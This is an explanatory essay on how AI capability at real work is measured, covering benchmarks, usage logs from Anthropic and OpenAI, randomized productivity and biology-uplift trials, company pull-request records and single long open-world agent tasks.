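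GDPx, a newer test from the research firm SemiAnalysis, suggests that finding the facts is a large part of the difficulty. In its finance tasks, a model has to search about 2,000 files from a simulated company purchase. Nearly every model scored 0% in finance and law when SemiAnalysis released the test on 2 November 2026, and the best overall score was 12%. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose fields such as chip design and biology, where they expect the best models to matter most, so the test isn't a sample of ordinary office work. Safety filters also lowered some models' scores.

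The February figures for GDPval and APEX-Agents are too old to compare directly with Fable 5.2's 41.3% on the RLI. OpenAI now uses a successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2. OpenAI reported this score itself, from an internal test, so outsiders can't verify the gain.

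### Code that passes its tests but not a review

Professionals may reject code that passes automatic tests. In a study published in March 2026, METR asked maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, to review fixes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified and that had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after METR adjusted for their also rejecting some human-written fixes that projects had accepted.

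Maintainers also consider things that even a sound test doesn't measure, such as whether the change fits the rest of the project and whether others can maintain it. If half of all passing fixes are unacceptable, a score of 80% means that about 40% of the tasks produce code that a project could use as is.

METR tested agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer models may do better. The agents also had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments, whereas human contributors often revise a change several times before a project accepts it. METR therefore doesn't present the result as a fundamental limit on what the agents could do.

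### What a self-contained task leaves out

The RLI, GDPval and APEX-Agents all give the agent one set of instructions and accept one submission. Brand and Burnham point out that people usually go back and forth with a client or manager to work out what is wanted. The organisers of the RLI checked that each brief was complete, so the agent never has to notice missing information, such as the size of a room. The tasks also lack the context of a real company, such as its policies, strategy and past decisions.

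A worker who does such tasks for a living also has to find clients, agree a price and deal with complaints. In many other occupations, computer work is a small part of the day. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* praises the model but excludes most jobs from its claims because they involve more than using a computer. Ho made a similar point about his own job at Epoch, which he didn't expect to lose even if AI could complete all the tasks he had tested.

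Brand and Burnham expect models that score highly on these tests to change jobs before replacing them. People would spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it. Checking could take up much of the time saved. A client who gave Fable 5.2 a hundred projects like those in the RLI could expect about 41 acceptable results, and would need someone who could tell which ones they were.

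## Usage logs from deployed models

Researchers chose the tasks in those tests of professional work, mostly ones that a stranger could do from written instructions. A usage log records what users asked a deployed model to do and what happened next. It includes the vague requests, changes of plan and abandoned jobs that test designers leave out. But users tend to avoid requests that they expect to fail, so a success rate from a log depends on their choices as well as on the model.

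### From conversations to success rates

AI companies hold the largest logs and keep most of them private. Anthropic's tool Clio has a model summarise each sampled conversation without personal details. It then groups similar summaries, names each group and drops any group with too few users. Researchers can count the groups without reading the conversations, but outsiders can't check whether the summaries were accurate.

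Some usage logs are public. *WildChat* (Zhao et al., 2024) published a million conversations from people who agreed to share their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT. Anyone can reclassify these conversations, but people who accept such an offer aren't typical users, and the models are now old. Public records on GitHub, where programmers share code, show whether a project accepted an agent's work, but not the attempts that a programmer discarded before submitting it.

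The results also depend on whether usage is counted by tokens or by people. In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. A count by tokens would therefore mostly describe the heaviest users, even though most researchers use far less.

Logs have no answer key, so someone has to infer success. A merged code change or a passing test is fairly good evidence. A user who says thanks and leaves is weaker evidence, since they may not have noticed a mistake. Companies usually have a model read the transcript and judge the outcome, and that judge makes errors of its own. Suppose it recognises 90% of real successes but also passes 20% of failures. If the true success rate is *s*, the measured rate is

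0.9*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*).

Such a judge would measure a true rate of 50% as 55%, and a true rate of 80% as 76%. This shrinks a real difference of 30 points to 21, and even a perfect model would score at most 90%.

### What people delegate and what they keep

Economists and OpenAI staff classified a sample of ChatGPT conversations in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). About 49% of messages asked for information or advice, and 40% asked the model to produce something. Among work messages, 56% asked it to produce something. Writing was the most common use at work, but about two-thirds of writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or criticise text that the user had supplied.

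The study also used each user's next message to judge whether an exchange had gone well. By July 2025, exchanges rated good were more than four times as common as those rated bad. This measures satisfaction, and a user who believes a false answer may also be satisfied. The data predate today's agents and cover only the consumer versions of ChatGPT.

OpenAI's researchers delegate much more, but they keep a similar kind of work for themselves. OpenAI sorted its researchers' agent use with Epoch AI's taxonomy of AI research and found that high-level planning was a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers, who work on the first stage of building a model, said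 they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's agent Codex, and one credited Codex with key insights.

People may do a task themselves even when a model could do it, because they enjoy it, because they are responsible for the result, or because explaining it would take longer than doing it.

### How Claude's success changes with task length

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic asked Claude questions about anonymised transcripts, including whether it had succeeded at the task and how long a person would have needed. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, the sample was one million conversations from Claude.ai, the consumer site, and one million transcripts from the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. All date from November 2025, just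 before the release of Claude Opus 4.5.

Claude succeeded somewhat less often on complex work. Anthropic's *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026) reports a 66% success rate on tasks requiring a college education. On the API, success fell from about 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more. Anthropic estimated that success fell to 50% on tasks of about 3.5 hours on the API and about 19 hours on Claude.ai.

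Claude.ai and the API ran the same models, so the gap of more than fivefold must come from how people used them. An API request often runs through a fixed program with nobody watching. On Claude.ai, people can split a long job into steps and correct each one before going on. They can also give up early on a job that is going badly, or never start one they expect to go badly. None of this happens in METR's tests, so a 19-hour figure from a chat log doesn't mean Claude could work through a 19-hour task alone.

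The March edition of the index uses a sample that Anthropic took from 5 to 12 February 2026, as it released Opus 4.6. PPC Land reports that experienced users succeeded about 10% more often than newer ones. Experienced users may have learned to write better requests, but people are also more likely to keep using Claude if it works well for them. Success rates can also change solely because the mix of users and questions changes. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations, partly because a Super Bowl advertising campaign brought in casual users with simple questions.

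### A better model with the same success rate

Suppose users send a model 100 requests in January, 80 easy and 20 hard. It succeeds on 80% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. By October, a better model succeeds on 90% of easy requests and 50% of hard ones, but users have noticed the improvement and now send as many hard requests as easy ones.

| | January | October |
|---|---|---|
| Easy requests | 64 of 80 succeed | 45 of 50 succeed |
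| Hard requests | 6 of 20 succeed | 25 of 50 succeed |
| Measured success rate | 70% | 70% |

The measured rate hasn't changed, although the model is better at both kinds of work. If users had kept sending the same mix of work as in January, the October model would have scored 82%.

Selection can also make an unchanged model appear to improve. Suppose users of the January model start with 50 easy and 50 hard requests, and it succeeds on 55. If they learn which requests fail and switch to 80 easy and 20 hard ones, its success rate rises to 70%.

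Researchers can reduce both problems by comparing tasks of similar difficulty. OpenAI, for example, groups tasks by how long they would take a person. But tasks that take the same time can differ in other ways, so within each group, users may still hand over harder work as they come to trust the agent, or stop handing over the kinds of work that go wrong.

### How often people step in

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, an Anthropic study from February 2026, examined how much freedom people give an agent and how that changes with experience. It used data from millions of interactions on the API and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

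Claude Code users have to approve each action unless they change the settings. According to jc-aiwiki, a third-party summary of the study, newer users had all actions approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for the most experienced users. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is the stretch of work between one message from the user and the next. If interruptions were independent, a ten-turn session would have a 40% chance of at least one interruption at the 5% rate and a 61% chance at the 9% rate.

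These two trends are compatible. A new user who approves every step can reject a bad one before it happens and has little need to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run and stops it when something looks wrong. Fewer approvals and more interruptions can therefore reflect a different way of supervising the agent, rather than less supervision or a worse agent. Anthropic also found that on the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it.

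Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users were gradually giving models more of the work they could already do.

Anthropic concludes that people give its models less freedom than the models can handle. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reposted by The Greek Courier, cautions about comparing its run times with METR's estimate of almost five hours for Opus 4.5. METR's figure is human working time, while Anthropic's is how long the model ran, so a short run doesn't prove that the user was holding the model back. Anthropic also sells the model and benefits if customers trust it with more. Users may have good reasons to supervise closely, since a wrong deletion can do far more harm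 than an hour of waiting.

### OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI's usage logs from its own researchers offer the most detailed public evidence on long tasks. To judge each task, OpenAI has an agent look for evidence of the outcome and estimate how long a person would have taken. OpenAI's September report left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which can distort the success rate. If 30 tasks out of 100 were uncertain and 46% of the others succeeded, the true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 32% to 62%.

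The September report counted a task as successful even if a researcher had helped, and a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. The November report gives the share of tasks that agents completed on their own, which rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

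The type of work mattered more than its length. The last column of this table combines figures from OpenAI with others from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report published by the Russian technology site iXBT.

| Task | What it involves | Success without help |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Watching a training run for problems | 79% |
| Technical questions | Answering a colleague's query | 72% |
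| Launching | Starting a training run | 35% |
| Environments | Building the settings in which models train or take tests | 29% |
| Inference code | Writing the software that runs finished models | 25% |

For broader categories between August and October, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

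Because success rates differ this much between tasks, a change in what researchers ask for can change the overall success rate. If half of all tasks were monitoring and half were inference code, agents would succeed on 52%. If monitoring fell to 30% of tasks, the overall rate would fall to 41% with no change in the agents. The actual shift may have raised the overall rate instead. OpenAI reports that technical help and monitoring, the two tasks on which agents do best, grew especially fast between January and August. But it also reports that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level work. OpenAI warns that part of the rise from March to October may come from what researchers chose to delegate.

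In September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, without human help, its agents were failing on about two-thirds of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Both claims can be true, because a system can complete some long tasks and still fail at most of them. But someone who read only the announcement would expect much more reliable agents than OpenAI's researchers had.

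### Naam's case against the benchmark trend

In November 2026, Naam argued from these logs in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it are badly misleading. His comparison uses 80% horizons.

In Naam's chart, METR's highest 80% horizon is about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. He estimates the horizon for newer models with a rule of thumb that it doubles with each gain of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. From OpenAI's logs, he calculates that agents there reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes. In a similar chart that Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model, the figure is about nine minutes. The benchmark-based estimates are much higher, at about nine hours for OpenAI (33 times the figure from its logs) and six hours for Google (41 times).

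Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools, and reports that this doesn't change his main conclusions. He also accepts that a specialist might need only a tenth of the time METR gives for humans, but says the gaps are much larger than tenfold.

He also finds that between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than predicted by an extrapolation of METR's chart or by *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress. This growth rate matters more for forecasts than the size of the gap. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if horizons at work doubled every 3.6 months, as METR finds on its own tasks, they would reach the benchmark's current level in a year and a half. If they grow more slowly than the benchmark, the gap will keep widening.

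### How much of the gap remains

Part of the 33-fold gap comes from extrapolation. The gap is 15-fold for OpenAI and 27-fold for Google when measured against the four hours in METR's chart instead of the nine hours that Naam projects. These figures understate the gap, because the companies were using newer models than Mythos Preview.

The human times also differ. METR's come from people new to the project, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) notes, while OpenAI's are estimates for people who may already know the code. If people who know the code need a tenth of METR's time, Naam's 33-fold gap shrinks to about threefold and his 41-fold gap to about fourfold. But tenfold is the top of the estimated range for how much faster they are, and nobody has timed OpenAI's researchers on these tasks.

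Requests that no agent could satisfy lower the measured 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. If one request in ten fails whatever the model does, because it is ambiguous or a server is down, the agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve as steep as the one METR fitted to Opus 4.5, that cuts the measured 80% horizon by about 70% and the 50% horizon by a third. If one request in five were impossible to satisfy, a model would have to succeed on every other request to reach 80%. Naam's correction covers some of this, but its size depends on a guess about how many requests are impossible.

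OpenAI's rule on human help has a similar effect. If a researcher steps in to speed up an agent that would have succeeded anyway, the task no longer counts as completed alone. In October, agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone. Earlier in the year, more than half of the successes on tasks of this length involved human help. If that was still true in October, the total success rate, with or without human help, would be over 70%.

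OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check of the claim about speed. The check uses the geometric midpoint of each group as its typical length, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and draws the type of curve METR uses through the two points.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
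| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 80% horizon hardly changed, which supports Naam. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months. It doubled about every five months, which is somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months. These horizons are very uncertain because there are only two data points per month, and the 80% horizons are extrapolations to much shorter tasks. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since he adjusted his figure upward and worked from OpenAI's whole chart.

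The two horizons grew at different rates because agents gained more on long tasks than a parallel shift of the curve would produce. A fixed share of hopeless requests wouldn't explain this, because it would lower a horizon without slowing its growth. Researchers may have started giving agents harder short tasks, or agents may still fail on short tasks for reasons mostly unrelated to length, such as missing context or misunderstanding what the researcher wanted. The published rates aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

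Naam's evidence is therefore strong on reliability. A manager would be badly wrong, at least inside these two companies, to treat METR's 80% horizon as the length of task that agents can do unchecked. The evidence that benchmarks overstate how fast ability is growing is weaker, because the result depends on the success rate chosen. Google has published data for only one period, so its data cannot be used to measure growth.

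The companies' interpretations are closer to Naam's than to the forecasts he criticises. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and finds that people remain involved even where agents have taken over parts of the work. OpenAI describes the benefits as uneven and its researchers as central. Both companies have an interest in reassuring regulators that AI isn't about to improve itself without human control.

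An agent that often fails can still be very useful to researchers who can quickly discard its failed attempts. In a small OpenAI poll reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer using a 2024 model. METR's review of Anthropic is also evidence against Naam's view. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress, though much of the evidence isn't public.

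### Pull requests on GitHub

A programmer who wants to change a shared project submits a pull request, which the project's maintainers accept or reject. Some AI agents now submit pull requests under their own names, so outsiders can count how many are accepted without asking an AI company for data. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) collected more than 456,000 of these agent requests, from five agents, in a public dataset called AIDev. They found that agents worked faster than people but had their requests accepted less often.

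*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) used 7,156 pull requests from AIDev to compare acceptance rates across types of task. Maintainers accepted 82.1% of changes to documentation and 66.1% of new features. This 16-point gap was larger than the typical difference between agents on the same type of task. Claude Code had the highest acceptance rates for documentation (92.3%) and new features (72.6%), while Cursor had the highest for bug fixes (80.4%). The acceptance rate for OpenAI's Codex ranged from 59.6% to 88.6% across nine types of task.

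An agent's overall acceptance rate therefore depends heavily on what people use it for. An agent that mostly corrects documentation will look better than an equally good one that mostly builds features. Even within a type of task, the agents were used by different people on different projects, and a maintainer who started the agent may accept its work more readily than one who receives it from a stranger. The data are from 2025, so they are a poor guide to how current versions would rank.

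Even the agent-written code that projects accept often needs further changes first. Watanabe and colleagues studied 567 pull requests that programmers had made with Claude Code in 157 projects (*On the Use of Agentic Coding*, 2025). Maintainers accepted 83.8% of them, but only 54.9% of the accepted ones went in without further changes. Projects therefore accepted about 46% of all the submissions unchanged.

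That 46% is close to METR's finding that maintainers would accept roughly half of the agents' fixes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, but the samples differ. Claude Code users chose the tasks and could correct or delete bad work before anyone else saw it, whereas METR's maintainers reviewed uncorrected fixes. Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of quality, because reviewers usually have limited time and a merged change can turn out to be faulty months later.

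### What logs and tests can each establish

Usage logs show which tasks people give to models and how much help the models need with them. The interventions in OpenAI's logs and the interruptions in Claude Code's logs would never appear in a test where the model isn't allowed to ask for help. Epoch AI gives the example of a researcher who coordinates five projects at once in a million lines of code, with no clear criterion for success. No benchmark in METR's suite resembles this work, but a log of the researcher's day would include it. Logs can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for.

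Unlike usage logs, tests use the same tasks for every model, so a higher score isn't the result of easier requests. Testers know the right answer or pay experts to judge, so they can catch errors that a satisfied user misses. They can also give a model work that no user would yet trust it with. Logs contain no evidence about tasks that people never tried, and users may avoid a task long after a new model can do it.

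The two methods could be combined. OpenAI could save a random sample of its researchers' requests from March, along with the code and data from that time, and run each new agent on all of them. Researchers would grade the results without knowing which agent had produced them. Every agent would get the same real requests, so OpenAI could work out how much of the rise from 23% to 46% came from better agents and how much from different requests. The sample would become less representative as the company's tools and problems changed, and it would still leave out the researcher's replies to the agent's questions. Outsiders would also need access to the requests to check the results, and those requests would contain much of what an AI company most wants to keep secret.

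## What use achieves, measured in trials and company records

A usage log shows how an agent did on the work it was given, but not how the user would have done without it. To learn that, researchers have to compare work done with a model against work done without one.

A model's own score is a poor guide to what people achieve with it, because they have to decide what to ask, recognise a good answer and act on it. Suppose a model answers 95% of well-described problems correctly, users describe 70% of their problems well enough, and they act on 80% of the correct answers. They would succeed with its help about 53% of the time (0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8). If they succeed 50% of the time on their own, the model would add only 3 percentage points to their success rate. Skilled users may do better, since they can catch the model's mistakes.

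Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is misleading, because keen or productive workers may adopt it first, and users choose which tasks to give it. Random assignment solves both problems. If a coin toss decides who may use the model, or on which tasks, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, so a difference too large to be chance comes from access to the model.

### Slower with AI, but convinced they were faster

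*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. The 16 developers had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on, and for nearly all of the 246 tasks a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, frontier models at the time.

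The developers took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The developers were reasonably good at predicting how long each task would take, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times. But they misjudged how AI affected those times, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them.

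Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues think the slowdown also came from the developers' deep knowledge of their projects and from unwritten conventions that a model couldn't read. They expect AI could save a lot of time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

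*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier trial that timed 96 Google engineers on a complex programming task. It estimated that AI made them about 21% faster, though with a large confidence interval. This result and METR's opposite one can both be right, because Google's engineers did a task set for a study, while METR's developers worked on projects they had helped to build.

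### When developers won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data an unreliable guide to the true speed-up.

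The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some declined to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

A few such omissions can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. With AI, seven of them take nine and a half hours each and the other three take two hours each, a total saving of 27.5%. If the developer submits only the first seven, the trial measures a saving of 5%.

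Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent ran and then couldn't say how long the first task had taken. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

METR believes its estimates are probably a lower bound on the speed-up. This is plausible but assumes developers know which tasks AI helps with most, and the first trial showed that they could badly misjudge the time saved. Their reluctance to work without AI is better evidence that they value the tools than of how much time the tools save. Even in 2025, some developers said working with AI took less effort.

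### Novices in a biology laboratory

Frontier models outperform experts on several written tests of biology, which raises the worry that they could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that knowledge helps novices with laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025 to attempt five tasks that model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence.

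The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and nine successes are too few to show that AI made no difference. The researchers had designed the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the internet group's actual rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

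After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. The estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI as without it, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from a moderate loss to more than a doubling. AI users also got further at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, though even this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

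The participants' chat logs help explain the gap between test scores and results. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but they often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. AI users therefore first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to request the right ones. An expert might have noticed the errors. Much of the work also depends on technique that is easier to show than to describe, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

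During the trial, people without AI grew more confident that it would have helped them, while those who had it came to think it was helping less.

The models were the frontier models of mid-2025, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. They ran without the safety classifiers that might have blocked answers. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, was one of two funders. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

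### Medical advice from a chatbot

The gap between how well the model performed alone and how well people performed with it was much larger in a trial of medical advice by University of Oxford researchers. They gave 1,298 members of the public written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what the patient should do. Participants were randomly assigned to use either one of three models from spring 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they liked.

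| | Model alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People given a chatbot did no better than the control group. A model tested alone is given the whole scenario, but a user decides which symptoms to mention and which of the model's suggestions to believe.

Better descriptions might not have been enough. In a German trial in March 2024, 600 people judged whether a case needed emergency care, a doctor or neither, before and after seeing advice based on the full description. Those who saw ChatGPT's advice were right 54.8% of the time before and 54.2% after. Those who saw advice from Ada, an app built for assessing symptoms, improved from 53.2% to 64.5%. Ada alone had solved 19 of the 27 cases, or 70%, so its users closed about two-thirds of the gap between their first answers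 and the app's. Both trials used models that are now more than two years old, and neither shows how people would do with a current model that asks good follow-up questions.

Participants in such trials look at the advice because the researchers ask them to, but real patients may not. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a field experiment in which researchers gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot, and only 17% used it. The study therefore estimates that the effect of using the chatbot was roughly five times the average effect of having access to it. The larger estimate applies only to patients who choose to use a chatbot when offered one. A health service needs the smaller estimate to predict the effect of offering one to everybody.

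### A company that doubled its pull requests

Company records can cover far more people than a trial, for longer and in their ordinary jobs. He, Agarwal and colleagues (*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Their data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly average per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

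Not all of this increase was due to AI. The early adopters had already been much more productive than their colleagues, so He et al. measured how much each developer's output changed over time and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same. If an adopter's output rises by 50% while those colleagues' output rises by 10%, only the difference of 40 percentage points counts as an effect of AI.

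The researchers' main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's pull requests by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use. But nobody assigned the tools at random, and productive developers may use AI more because they have more work to do. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who haven't yet adopted AI, give average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

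There is little sign that people split one change into several to meet the public target, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and features and bug fixes grew faster than the total. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, which is too small to distinguish from chance. This fits METR's 2025 finding that AI was least helpful in large, mature projects.

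The extra code needed review, but the number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the number of pull requests, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company didn't have to reverse a larger share of its changes, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But that measure misses many defects and gives little indication of how hard the code will be to maintain.

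The company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, and its spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. The company set no limit on AI use, so He and colleagues regard its results as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

### Where the gain goes

More pull requests don't necessarily mean more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers. Commits, which are saved changes to code, rose by 40% with autocomplete, 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and 180% with autonomous agents as well. According to MIT Sloan, the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%.

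Writing code is only one step toward a release. Somebody also has to decide what to build, review the changes, test the whole product and approve it. If writing code takes four of a job's ten days and AI makes that step 2.8 times as fast, the job still takes about 7.4 days, and output rises by only 35%.

Demirer and colleagues measure how poorly AI work replaces human work in this chain with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which they estimate at 0.25. At zero, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions. A standard formula in economics, with equal weight on both kinds of work, is

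output = (½*A*^ρ + ½*H*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

*A* is the AI's contribution and *H* is the human one, both starting at 1. With σ at 0.25, ρ is −3. If *A* rises to 2.8 and *H* stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited AI work would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are an illustrative assumption, but with any similar mix, people's time soon becomes the limit.

A company can loosen that limit by reviewing less, as the company in He and colleagues' study did, and the number of merged changes then keeps rising. But customers may not benefit from the extra changes. On four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. Use may take time to catch up, and a count of releases doesn't capture improvements within each release. Still, a manager who counts commits would greatly overestimate how much more software the team is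 delivering.

### Results that expire

The biology trial took almost eight months from first session to publication. GPT-5 came out during the trial, and Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 by the time the results appeared. METR now finds that time horizons on checkable software tasks double every 3.6 months, and at that rate they would more than quadruple over that period. Laboratory skills may not improve that fast, but a result from mid-2025 can't rule out a larger effect with a model from late 2026.

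Findings about users may last longer than estimates of how much models speed up work, because a better model doesn't by itself make people better at judging how much time it saves them or give a company more reviewers. These findings can still change if models learn to ask for missing information, or to check work well enough that people can safely stop checking it themselves.

Company records avoid some of the delay, because they span several generations of models. But He and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of growing use. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, a month without a launch, that date appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

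METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, so that developers will agree to work without AI for a while. It may also go back to giving everyone the same task. That would stop developers from holding back the work AI does best, but a self-contained task leaves out much of the project knowledge that made AI a hindrance in 2025.

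## Single long tasks and deployed products observed from outside

Trials and company records average over many people and tasks. Researchers can also give an agent one long real-world job and study closely how it went. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) call this an open-world evaluation in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*.

The agent works with live services instead of a sealed test environment, on a job that would take a person days or weeks. Testers run only one or a few such tasks and judge the results mainly by reading the agent's logs. They may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the skill they are testing, such as a CAPTCHA or a crashed server, but they record each intervention. These criteria are flexible, and Kapoor and colleagues include an experiment in which Claude plays Pokémon, although the game is a sealed environment. They exclude Anthropic's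 use of agents to find security holes in the Firefox browser because the aim was to fix Firefox rather than to study the agents.

### What one success proves

A single success shows that an agent can do a task but gives very little evidence of how often it would succeed. If ten teams each try an agent that succeeds 10% of the time, there is a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) that at least one will have a success to report, and readers may never hear about the failures.

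Estimating pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts succeed, would take many runs, which few testers can afford on tasks this long. Anthropic spent about $20,000 having Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a computer, so a hundred repetitions would cost about $2 million. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that open-world evaluations also can't rank models, because results may vary more between runs of the same agent than between different agents.

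They value these evaluations as early warnings. If an agent can do something once with a lot of help and a large budget, cheaper and more reliable versions may follow, and the warning gives institutions some time to prepare.

### An app for $25, and ten days of waiting

Kapoor and colleagues began their project, CRUX, by asking an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the other steps publishing requires, such as security certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and Apple's review. The agent ran Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from several developers.

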